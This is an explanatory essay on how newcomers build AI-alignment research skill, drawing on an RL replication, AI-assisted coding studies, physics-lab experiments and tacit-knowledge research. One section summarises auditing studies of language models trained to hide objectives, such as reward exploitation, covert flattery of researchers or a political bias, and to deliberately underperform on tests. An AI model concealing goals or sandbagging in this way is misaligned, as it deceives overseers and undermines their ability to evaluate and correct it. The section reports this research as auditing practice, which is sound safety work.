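His account is good evidence of how a project like this can teach, because he describes the mistakes that led him to each habit. A reader can see why eight months of slow, confusing failures would lead someone to keep a log. The account is much weaker evidence of how much he improved, because he didn't test himself on a second project or compare himself with anyone who had spent the time differently. His disappointment about his research ability is perhaps more believable than his satisfaction with his engineering, since people usually want to think that a long project was worth it. But it is hard to judge your own research taste, and any benefit could take years to appear.

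The account also can't show how often this happens. *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* describes a similar project, in which the author spent two years building an AI for the strategy game CodeCraft, mainly to learn. After thousands of runs, the author claims only to have "picked up a trick or two". Both writers stayed with their projects long enough to have lessons to publish.

### The advice of 2018

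Advice to reimplement papers was common at the time. In November 2018 OpenAI released *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free course that included an essay by Joshua Achiam on how to enter the field. Achiam told readers to write their own short, correct versions of the main algorithms, starting with simple ones. He warned that broken reinforcement learning code nearly always fails silently, meaning the program runs normally but the agent never learns.

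Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at Google Brain, gave similar advice that month in *ML Engineering for AI Safety & Robustness*, a guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She and Daniel Ziegler, an engineer at OpenAI, also described their routes into safety work on the organisation's podcast. Ziegler had left a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford, spent about six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interviews, and got the job. In 2019 he was the first author of the OpenAI paper that applied Christiano's method to GPT-2. His example is encouraging, but he had a large head start because Stanford had already admitted him to a doctorate in the subject.

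There was good reason to think reimplementing a paper would teach something that reading it didn't. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) reproduced a well-known program that learned to play video games, and noted in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* that papers can't always describe every important setting and engineering solution. Anyone who reproduces a paper has to work out the missing parts. The trainee learns a lot from this, but may spend weeks recovering a number that the original researchers could have emailed them.

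Rahtz disagreed with the usual advice on one point, warning against writing a reinforcement learning algorithm yourself if it is only one component of a larger system, because when the system fails you won't know whether the fault is in the algorithm or somewhere else. This is compatible with Achiam's advice to build the algorithms one at a time. But it suggests that Christiano's paper, in which two networks learn from each other's output, was a poor choice for a first replication. Rahtz himself recommends papers with few components.

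The advice suited a period when people had to write most of the code themselves and companies were hiring engineers who could. Recommendations about what to learn first have since changed.

### Which parts of the work reappear at scale

If Thorndike and Woodworth are right, Rahtz's practice should help with work on frontier models only where the two share elements. The table lists the main elements they may share.

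| Element | In the replication | On a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging silent failures | Training runs, but the agent doesn't learn | The same problem, with many more places to look |
| Logging | A record for one person, over months | A record that colleagues can also use |
| Checking against a baseline | Seeing whether a standard algorithm can learn the task first | Seeing whether a new method beats the existing one in a small run first |
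| Training across many machines | A few machines and up to 16 worker processes | Thousands of chips, some of which fail during the run |
| Working in shared code | One author, who knows every line | A large codebase that many people change at once |
| Runs that nobody can repeat | Three repeats for about $15 | One attempt that costs millions of dollars |

The skills in the first three rows should carry over fairly well, but small projects hardly exercise those in the last three. Rahtz did learn some distributed programming, but he didn't routinely lose machines. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours. Keeping a run like that going takes dedicated work that nobody can practise on a laptop.

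Costly runs are a less clear case. Rahtz could always try again, but his runs were slow enough to teach him to think before starting one, and that habit should be even more valuable when a run costs millions. The newcomer with GPT-2 Small gets an answer within minutes and so has no reason to develop that habit.

How much the gaps matter depends on the job. Even at the largest companies, many experiments use small models, and a safety researcher may rely on a specialist team to keep the big runs going. A study that followed people from replications into frontier work could show where they struggle, but nobody seems to have published one.

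### What is left when AI writes the code

A bigger change since 2018 is that AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80% of the company's production code by June 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Writing the first version of a published algorithm is a well-defined task of this kind.

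Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, and that humans remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work.

That conclusion gives a trainee little idea of how much skill engineers still need, because being involved could mean anything from typing a one-line instruction to spending a day rewriting the code.

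The conclusion may also go out of date quickly, and other companies may differ. In an interview a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the question at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Depending on the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)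 discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

At OpenAI, people still choose the research goals and which findings to follow up, and they make the final decision on whether to expand, halt or release a system. Most of that is research taste, the ability Rahtz thought his replication had improved least. Someone also has to notice when the AI's code is wrong. Rahtz got a lot of practice at finding errors by making his own mistakes and tracking them down, which a trainee with a coding agent can largely avoid.

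### An experiment with and without an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when an AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of them a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution on request.

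Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding bugs. Those who had worked with AI averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur in about one in a hundred such experiments. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had fixed them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

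The group with the AI assistant finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some people spent several minutes writing a single question to the assistant. However, all 26 people in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI did not.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

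| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
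| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the people without AI. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the stronger programmers may have asked better questions. The study randomised only whether people worked with AI.

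That comparison also differs from a practice project. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could, while a trainee's main aim is to learn. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later. The assistant was an old chat model. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents that write code on their own, since the user doesn't have to think of a question, but they didn't test this.

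In another experiment, AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. On tests taken without AI, the students who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and the advantage was still there a week later. The quality of essays they wrote unaided changed little. Much of the difference from the programmers' results may be because the programmers were rushing to finish a task, while the students were trying to learn. The tests may also explain much of it, because an assistant that explains a subject well can teach facts without giving anyone practice at finding errors. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI improves immediate performance while later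 unaided ability stays flat or falls, but the result varies a lot with how people and AI work together.

For someone reproducing Christiano's paper today, the results suggest dividing the work with an AI. Rahtz wasted hours getting incompatible versions of graphics software to run, and an AI could have done that without him missing much of the education. The unscaled images are different, because noticing that something didn't make sense and refusing to move on until it did was probably the most useful habit he practised. A trainee could try to write down an explanation for a failure before asking the AI for one. They would probably still finish much sooner than Rahtz did, leaving time for the kind of extension he recommends to people who also want to improve at research, where they couldn't rely on a published result to know what to expect.

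## Physics teaching laboratories: known answers and open decisions

Rahtz knew what his program should eventually do, but he had to work out how to get it there. In a traditional first-year physics lab, students know both the answer and the method in advance. Physics educators have compared these labs with ones that leave more decisions to students, often with a hundred or more people in each group. Their studies are the closest controlled evidence on whether people learn more by replicating a known result or by doing open-ended work. The setting still differs from alignment research, since the students were mostly in their first year at university, many never meant to become researchers, and physics has a settled theory to check answers against.

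### Nine courses and no gain in the exam

Many universities run labs to help students understand their lectures. *Introductory physics labs* (Holmes and Wieman, 2018) reported a test of whether they do, covering nearly 3,000 students in nine courses at three institutions. The lab was optional in every course, so students who took it could be compared with students who didn't. But the comparison wasn't fair, because the two groups differed in other ways. For example, many medical schools require a physics course with a lab, which gave some students a separate reason to enroll in it.

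The researchers dealt with this by comparing each student's scores on exam questions about topics that had a lab activity with their scores on questions about topics that had none.

lab benefit = (score on lab topics − score on other topics, averaged over students who took the lab) − (the same difference, averaged over students who did not)

Suppose that students who took the lab average 78% on lab topics and 73% on topics the lab didn't cover, while the other students average 70% and 65%. The first group is 8 points ahead on both sets of topics, so the formula gives a benefit of zero, although the gap on lab topics alone would look like a benefit.

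None of the nine measured benefits of the labs was larger than 2%, and all were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because the labs took up two of the six weekly teaching hours, Holmes and Wieman thought it reasonable to hope for a gain of about 30% on lab topics. They also found no benefit on midterm exams or on questions that needed only conceptual reasoning.

The correction would miss a general improvement in physics, because that would raise both scores and cancel out in the subtraction. But the instructors had designed these labs to teach particular topics, and the labs didn't teach them. This result counts against reproducing a paper mainly to understand its ideas, and fits Rahtz's suspicion that he would have learned more concepts by reading. The result has little bearing on experimental skill, which the exams didn't test.

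To find out why the labs taught so little, Holmes and Wieman interviewed 32 students who had taken introductory labs and later spent a summer doing research. The only thinking these students remembered doing in structured labs was analysing data and checking whether they could finish in time. Their instructors had chosen the equations, the expected value, the data to collect and sometimes which buttons to press. In the summer projects the students did nearly everything themselves, and they could get stuck, take a break and come back with a new idea. But their supervisors set the research goals, so even real research gave them little practice at choosing a problem.

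A trainee who runs someone else's interpretability notebook from top to bottom is doing a structured lab. Rahtz also knew his answer in advance, but his project wasn't a structured lab because he made the decisions himself. The interviews suggest that who makes the decisions matters more than whether the answer is known.

### A hundredth of a second

One experiment comes up again and again in this research. Students hang a weight on a string and test whether its period, the time it takes to swing out and back, depends on how far they pull it aside. The textbook formula is

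T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length of the string and g is the strength of gravity. The release angle doesn't appear, so a pendulum released from 20 degrees should take exactly as long as one released from 10. But the formula is an approximation for small swings. A better one is

T ≈ 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16)

where θ is the release angle in radians. For a pendulum about 80 centimetres long, the textbook formula gives 1.8 seconds and the better one gives:

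- from 10 degrees (0.175 radians): 1.8 × 1.0019 = 1.803 seconds
- from 20 degrees (0.349 radians): 1.8 × 1.0076 = 1.814 seconds

The real difference is about 0.010 seconds. To decide whether they have seen it, students divide the difference between their two measurements by the combined uncertainty:

t′ = (A − B) / √(δA² + δB²)

Here A and B are the measured periods, and δA and δB are their uncertainties. If the value is below 1, the students can't tell the periods apart. If it is above 3, the periods are probably different, and anything in between is unclear. To reach 3 with a difference of 0.010 seconds, they need to know each period to within about 0.0024 seconds.

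Suppose that starting and stopping a stopwatch by hand adds an error of about 0.2 seconds. Timing several pendulum swings together divides that error among them, and averaging repeated measurements reduces it further by a factor of the square root of the number of repeats.

| Measurement at each angle | Uncertainty in the period | Typical t′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 swing, timed once | 0.2 seconds | 0.04 |
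| 5 swings, timed once | 0.04 seconds | 0.2 |
| 20 swings, timed once | 0.01 seconds | 0.7 |
| 20 swings, timed 18 times | 0.0024 seconds | 3 |

The measurements in the last row take about 22 minutes of swinging in total for the two angles. Students could save time by letting the pendulum swing 50 times, but air resistance gradually shrinks the swing, so a pendulum released from 20 degrees wouldn't stay near 20, and students can't look up the best compromise in the textbook.

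Students who take a few quick timings and stop will conclude that the textbook is right. In the open-ended version, instructors tell them to improve the measurement, whatever they found. Holmes and Wieman show one student's three rounds of data. The first agreed with the formula. The second, with more trials and swings, showed a difference between the two periods. In the third, the student added more angles, and the points began to trace the curve that the θ² term predicts. Another student said in an interview that the experiment had taught them not to go in "with bias".

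### Instructions that fade away

Holmes, Wieman and Bonn (2015), in *Teaching critical thinking*, tested whether students would keep improving their measurements once nobody was telling them to. The study took place in a two-semester first-year course at a Canadian university. The comparison group, about 130 students in 2012–13, did the experiments in the usual way. The next year's class, about the same size, did the same experiments, but instructors told them to compare each result with another result or with a formula, decide what the comparison meant, and act on it, usually by taking better data. They also got marks for doing this.

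The instructors withdrew this support in stages, dropping the written instructions first, then the marks, and finally their own encouragement. By weeks 16 and 17, both classes worked from identical instructions.

In week 2, nearly all the trained students proposed or made changes to their methods when instructed to. At the end of the course, more than half did so without being told to, compared with almost nobody in the other class. Overall, the trained students were 12 times as likely to propose or make changes.

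The trained students also became more willing to doubt a formula. The week 17 experiment used an electrical circuit for which the textbook formula predicts a straight line through zero. Other parts of the circuit add resistance, which shifts the line. Over three-quarters of the trained students noticed the mismatch, nearly four times the share in the comparison class, and more than half explained it correctly. In the week 2 pendulum experiment, few students in either class had noticed any disagreement, and many of the trained students wrote that they wanted better data so that it would agree with the formula. Holmes and colleagues think students had to learn to trust their own measurements before they could question the textbook.

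About a third of the students took a second-year lab course with different instructors and longer, more complex experiments. In one experiment the formula again left something out, and 40% of the trained students gave the correct physical explanation, compared with 10% of the others. The trained students also kept changing their methods about as often as they had at the end of first year. Most of Catrambone and Holyoak's students failed to use an analogy without a hint after a week, so a habit that lasts for a year in a new course is impressive. This is still fairly near transfer, from one physics lab to another.

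The study's biggest weakness is that its comparison group was the previous year's class. Anything else that changed between the two years could have contributed to the results, although the classes began with almost equal scores on a mechanics test (77% and 76%). The second-year result also comes from small groups, with about 19 of 48 trained students (40%) compared with about 4 of 39 others (10%). The second-year instructions hinted that the formula might need changing, so the unprompted changes of method are better evidence of a lasting habit. Students chose whether to continue to second year, but those who did had behaved much like their classmates in first year.

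The measurements also had problems. The person who assessed most of the notebooks could tell which class they came from, because one class pasted in printouts. A second assessor, who couldn't tell, checked about a tenth of them and mostly agreed. In week 17, the comparison class had two hours for the circuit, while the trained class had three. The trained students had also spent months learning to write down their decisions, so they may simply have recorded more of them. These problems seem unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference, but they could account for part of the smaller ones. In the second year, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how sophisticated their written reasoning was.

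The gain seems limited to what the students practised. Wieman and Holmes (2015), in *Measuring the Impact of Introductory Physics Labs on Learning*, found that redesigning a lab around building and testing models still had no effect on final exam results. Smith, Stein and Walsh, in *Direct measurement of the impact of teaching experimentation in physics labs*, compared a traditional lab with one designed to teach experimentation. Students in the second lab experimented more like experts. Their exam results were no different, although the experimentation labs covered only half as many physics topics, according to Physics World. Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected both results, since a written exam has little in common with experimental decisions such as how many times to let a pendulum swing.

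*Toolboxes and handing students a hammer* (Holmes, Kumar and Bonn, 2018), a later study of the same course, found that even the trained habit is easy to disrupt. Students used three methods to measure how strongly plexiglass bends light, all of which should give a value of about 1.48. Misreading the protractor, a common mistake, gives about 2, and a subtler error gives about 1.41. Comparing the three values is the obvious way to notice an error.

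One trained class began that session with a half-hour exercise on a new tool for combining several measurements into one average. These students then compared their values no more often than untrained students did. More of them calculated the average than in the next trained class, which hadn't done the exercise that day. If one of the values is wrong, averaging just hides the problem. In both trained classes, the students who made comparisons followed them up well.

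So the students who had just learned the new tool could still compare, but they had a reason to think the session was about something else. In the radiation problem, people got a hint about which idea to use, and here the exercise worked as a hint towards the wrong one. Someone who has just learned a new interpretability method could easily make the same mistake. The three classes were from different years, so this comparison has the same weakness as the 2015 study.

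### When students want the textbook to be right

Stein, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Confirming what we know*, read the lab notes of 107 groups who did the pendulum experiment in the first session of an open-ended course. The groups came from two universities and a community college. About 37% measured precisely enough to tell the two periods apart, so their data contradicted the formula they had just been given.

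In 30% of the groups, students wrote down at least one questionable research practice. Of those groups, 70% were trying to confirm the formula, and another 20% showed signs of this along with unclear or opposite aims. Three groups deliberately inflated their uncertainty. One made its uncertainties about ten times larger because the students "liked the low" values of t′ this produced. In the pendulum example, a tenfold increase would turn a t′ of 3 into 0.3 and make a real discovery look like agreement.

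Most of the practices were milder than cheating, such as calling a result good because it agreed with the formula, or blaming an error the students hadn't identified. The 30% therefore isn't a rate of cheating. It may also understate how common these practices were, because it includes only what students were willing to write in notes that an instructor would mark. Groups trying to confirm the formula were less likely to reject it when their data contradicted it.

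Stein and colleagues suspect that students pick up this habit in earlier labs, where the aim is to get the right answer. If so, this is negative transfer, and it closely resembles the newcomer who keeps "fixing" her code until the expected effect appears. But they didn't compare students with different histories, and people who had never been in a lab might also trust a textbook over their own measurements. The rate of questionable practices differed significantly between two semesters at the same institution, which suggests that instructors can influence it.

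Expecting a known answer can also be useful. For months, Rahtz correctly assumed that the published method worked and his code didn't. Descamps, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Productive Confirmation Framing in an Introductory Lab*, followed three students who were testing whether the pendulum's period depends on the angle. In their data, the period increased slightly but steadily from 10 degrees to 40. One student thought the pattern was too strong to ignore. The other two assumed it was an error, because in theory the angle shouldn't matter, and looked for its source. They asked whether the way they released the weight could affect the period, whether the effect would be larger at larger angles, and what different graphs of the data would show. Students who hadn't expected a particular answer might not have investigated the increase.

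But then the two redrew the graph on a larger scale, so that the line looked flat. The third student agreed, and the group told the class that the data fitted the formula. They had measured an increase of 0.042 seconds and attributed it to human error, though it was very close to the increase of about 0.04 seconds that the better formula predicts for a pendulum like theirs, with a period of about 1.3 seconds. They showed both graphs, so they weren't hiding anything, and their uncertainty was too large to establish whether the increase was real. Timing five swings gave them an uncertainty of 0.04 seconds per measurement. Averaging five such measurements at each angle would bring t′ to about 1.7, which counts as unclear.

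This is a single group, which the researchers chose because it was surprising. It suggests that a trainee's expectations help most while she is looking for mistakes, and become a problem when she has to decide what the result means. In a replication, those two stages are hard to tell apart because finding the mistake and getting the expected answer usually happen together.

Teaching can change what students expect, though perhaps not how much initiative they take. In *Instructing nontraditional physics labs*, Sundstrom, Fussell and colleagues (2023) filmed a session in which a teaching assistant encouraged 19 students to try to disprove an explanation instead of confirming one. Five of the seven groups adopted this aim, but the assistant was less successful at getting students to see the conclusions as theirs to reach. Students can apparently try to disprove an explanation just because they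 are following instructions.

### Unknown to whom?

Instructors can have students investigate something that physicists know and students don't, such as the pendulum's extra hundredth of a second, or something that nobody knows. The first is far easier to arrange. In *Experiences in improving introductory physics labs*, a 2018 reply to readers, Holmes and Wieman wrote that it wasn't clear whether the answer had to be unknown to everyone or only to the students, and left the question for future research.

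If it is enough that trainees don't know the answer to an exercise, organisers of alignment training can reuse the same exercise every year and tell people afterwards whether they were right. If the answer must be unknown to everyone, trainees have to do real research, and feedback may take years or never come.

The best recent evidence addresses a related question, whether practice has to resemble important research. In *CURE-like, not cure-all*, Markert, Verostek and colleagues (2026) studied a Cornell University course with 1,114 students. Some sections used springs, pendulums and circuits. Others used tabletop detectors for muons, particles that arrive from the upper atmosphere and that physicists still use in research. In the second semester, working particle physicists visited the muon sections to explain how the students' work related to their own. Students in both kinds of section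 had a lot of freedom and worked on questions whose answers they, and often their instructors, didn't know. The room timetable determined which sections got the detectors, and students couldn't tell which sections these were when they enrolled.

Students in both groups improved on average. After allowing for missing answers, Markert and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in critical thinking about experiments, confidence, or sense of belonging, control and recognition. The muon students scored 0.14 standard deviations lower on critical thinking, but that gap may not mean much, because the test was about a weight on a spring, which is closer to what the other students had been using.

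This is mildly encouraging for people who practise on small models, since working with research equipment didn't make students better at experimental reasoning in general. But nobody tested whether the muon students would do better in a particle physics laboratory, the nearest equivalent of work on a frontier model. The study also doesn't settle the question Holmes and Wieman raised, because neither group was working on anything new to science.

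### Searching a model for a planted secret

Planted-answer tasks bring the first kind of unknown into alignment research. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in the way training rewards a model, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 exercise, investigators tried to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests, but only sending the models text and reading their replies was not enough.

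Few practice projects combine this much uncertainty with a clear answer at the end. But the result shows how well the teams searched, not whether searching made anyone better at later research. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't take part again.

Sheshadri and colleagues made repetition easier by training and releasing 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The models don't readily admit their behaviour when asked. The investigators in the published tests were AI agents, so the success rates don't measure how well people would do. The agents had ten guesses per investigation and identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which generated many varied openings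 for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. Agents succeeded 22% of the time on average on the hardest group of models, and no tool helped much.

The agents often had the evidence and misread it. For example, one model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and some agents that received summaries describing this concluded that the model was flattering the user. Some tools made agents worse. One that was supposed to make the models more honest led them to report faults they didn't have. The agents wasted time following these up, and success fell to 22%. The three students with the pendulum also found it easier to collect good data than to work out what it meant. A trainee could practise interpreting evidence on the released models, and a mentor could go through her wrong guesses with her.

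Planted behaviours may be poor preparation for natural ones, though. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on a narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of it, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than a fault that emerges from ordinary training. A trainee might get good at spotting the traces of planting. Because each of the 56 models has a hidden behaviour, she would also learn to expect one, just as the physics students expected the formula to hold. Organisers could mix in models with nothing planted and not say how many, so that "I found nothing unusual" would sometimes be the right answer.

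## Laser builders and doctoral students: research skill that is not written down

When a mentor goes through a trainee's wrong guesses with her, she may give some help that nobody could have written in a guide. In *The Tacit Dimension*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong theory about it.

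Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, extends the point from physical skills to judgement. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of each disease, but students can't use the list until they have practised at the bedside under a teacher. Polanyi argues that people can teach these skills without being able to put them fully into words. A teacher's instructions always leave a gap, he says, and the pupil has to discover by her own effort what the teacher couldn't tell her.

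These examples are good evidence that tacit knowledge exists, but not that it has to come from another person. Most cyclists learn to balance largely by wobbling and falling off, and Rahtz developed his suspicion of unexplained results alone, by losing months to bugs. Someone choosing between a solo project and a mentor needs to know which kinds of research skill people can learn from their own failures. The sociologist Harry Collins found some evidence on this in laboratories that were trying to copy each other's equipment.

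### A laser that nobody built from print

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Other groups hadn't got beyond about half that pressure, because electricity tends to jump through dense gas as a spark instead of spreading evenly. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

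In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill spread. He interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, and at the five North American ones through which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried with internal reports as well as published articles. Apart from the inventors, the laboratories learned from others that already had working lasers, through visits, phone calls or people moving between them. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser failed. Even a visit to a laboratory with a working laser was often not enough, and groups had to go back or phone again.

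Some of what the instructions left out seemed too trivial to mention. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A circuit diagram shows a wire running from a large capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the wire too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode.

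Written instructions could also make people too careful. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British group found this impossible, and Collins estimates that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group had filed the shape roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

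Some of the missing knowledge could have been written down, but the laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A later article gave far more detail, including manufacturers' part numbers, but an American group that planned to follow it still phoned its authors first, and switched from aluminium to graphite electrodes after the call. Collins accepts that someone might one day build the laser from written sources alone. He also says that he chose an unusually favourable case, since the field was so new that scientists hadn't learned its tricks during their training.

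### Silk thread and pork fat

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a case with less secrecy. A material's *quality factor*, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations fade. Physicists wanted a material with a high Q for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, while nobody in the West had measured more than about 50 million.

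In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q value. The Russian physicist returned in 1999, and they worked together for about 90 hours in a week and measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder from a thread in a vacuum, makes it vibrate and times how long the vibration takes to die away. Anything that drains energy from the crystal makes the measured Q too low. The Glasgow group changed several parts of its method after watching the Russian work.

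| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping out the air | About two and a half hours before every run | About half as long, saving the best vacuum for the final measurement |
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk |
| Length of thread | Similar to the threads planned for full-sized detectors | As short as possible, so that it was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal |
| Grease on the thread | A laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from the skin behind someone's ear |
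| Several runs with the same low Q | Tempted to accept the value after a morning | Days of small adjustments before believing it |

A book by the Russian group already recommended a fatty film, and mentioned pork fat, but did not specify how much to use. By the time Collins visited, a Glasgow physicist could look at the band of grease on a crystal and guess that there was slightly too little. The leader of the Glasgow team thought patience was the most important thing they had learned. The group had been too ready to treat a repeatable result as the right one, like the physics students who took a few quick timings of a pendulum and stopped.

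A better crystal may explain part of the Glasgow group's later success. After his first visit, the Russian left behind a piece of sapphire, on which the group tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks. He then checked his notebooks and found that this piece was worse than he had said. In 1999 he brought a different one. The new crystal can't be the whole explanation, because an American-grown crystal also gave a high value. An Australian group also reported an independent replication in July 1999, so working with someone from Moscow was probably a shortcut rather than the only route.

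The visits also convinced the Glasgow group that the Russian results were real, months before it managed a high measurement itself. Without that confidence, it might reasonably have given up. Someone who reproduces a well-established machine learning result already has this confidence, but may not know how long to keep trying. Collins suggests that scientists should publish how many attempts an experiment took at first and how many it takes now. A figure like that could have helped Rahtz, who badly underestimated how long his replication would take.

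### Short courses, two years later

Collins's cases concern single techniques, but Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017) looked at research skill more broadly in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*. They followed 294 doctoral students in the life sciences at 53 American universities. Of these students, 48 had attended a *boot camp* (two days to two weeks) or a *bridge programme* (four to eight weeks) just before or after their first year. These courses most often covered data analysis, programming, experimental design and academic writing.

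Each student submitted a research proposal or report written alone before starting the doctorate, and another at the end of each of the first two years. Two biologists scored each one without knowing who wrote it. The researchers also counted publications and surveyed students about their confidence and their place in the academic community.

Across 115 comparisons, no difference between the two groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, two to four comparisons passed the usual threshold, all in favour of students who had not taken a course. Chance alone would produce about six:

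115 × 0.05 ≈ 6

Earlier studies had found that students valued such courses highly. The contrast is another reason to be wary of the MATS scholars' self-ratings.

The study could still have missed a useful effect. With 48 students in one group and 246 in the other, the margin of error on a difference in scores is roughly:

1.96 × √(1/48 + 1/246) ≈ 0.31 standard deviations

The course would have needed a true effect of about 0.44 standard deviations, which is large for a few days' teaching, to have an 80% chance of passing even the uncorrected threshold.

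Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, raised other objections on behalf of an organisation that runs two-day coding workshops. The 48 students had taken courses with different aims, so courses that didn't try to improve writing could have hidden the effect of one that did. Doctoral programmes may also teach the same material later, letting other students catch up. In the organisation's own survey of 530 people, 77% said they were more confident with the tools they had learned, but confidence is a poor guide to skill. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of short courses for ear, nose and throat surgeons, found benefits in the first six months, but longer-term benefits were uncertain.

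Feldon and colleagues think the courses may have been too compressed, since people generally remember more when they spread practice out. They also suggest that some courses came too early. In previous research, doctoral students improved little at experimental design and data analysis until they could use the literature well and frame a testable hypothesis. If alignment works the same way, newcomers may learn more from a practice project if they do some serious reading first.

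### Colleagues a few years ahead

Most doctoral students have a supervisor, but often spend more time with *postdocs*, researchers who have finished a doctorate and work in someone else's laboratory. In *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development*, Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019) studied whose involvement was associated with improvement in students' research skills. They recruited 336 students and analysed data from 297. Each year for four years, they scored 12 research skills from a piece of writing that each student had done alone. In the second year, the students also reported who took part in activities such as discussing ideas, designing experiments and interpreting data.

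About 35% of the students improved steadily. Roughly half stayed level or got slightly worse, which is discouraging after four years of doctoral training, though the measure covers only what shows in writing. Steady improvement was more common where postdocs took part in laboratory discussions. Just having postdocs in the laboratory made no detectable difference, and neither did any of the supervisors' activities.

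The paper describes students as over four times as likely to improve when postdocs joined in, but the figure of 4.2 is a ratio of odds:

odds = chance of improving / chance of not improving

Suppose that 20% of students improve in laboratories where postdocs stay out of discussions. Their odds of improving are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.2 gives odds of 1.05 for students in laboratories where postdocs take part. That is a 51% chance, about two and a half times as high. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 1.59 to 11.10, so the chance could be anywhere from 28% to 74%.

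Students were not randomly assigned to laboratories, so a laboratory with talkative postdocs may also have more money, a better atmosphere or stronger students. Students who join in more may also notice more of what their colleagues do. Between 31% and 57% of the writing scores were missing, depending on the year. The result for supervisors is also hard to interpret, because if nearly all of them take part in discussions, the survey can't show what happens when they don't.

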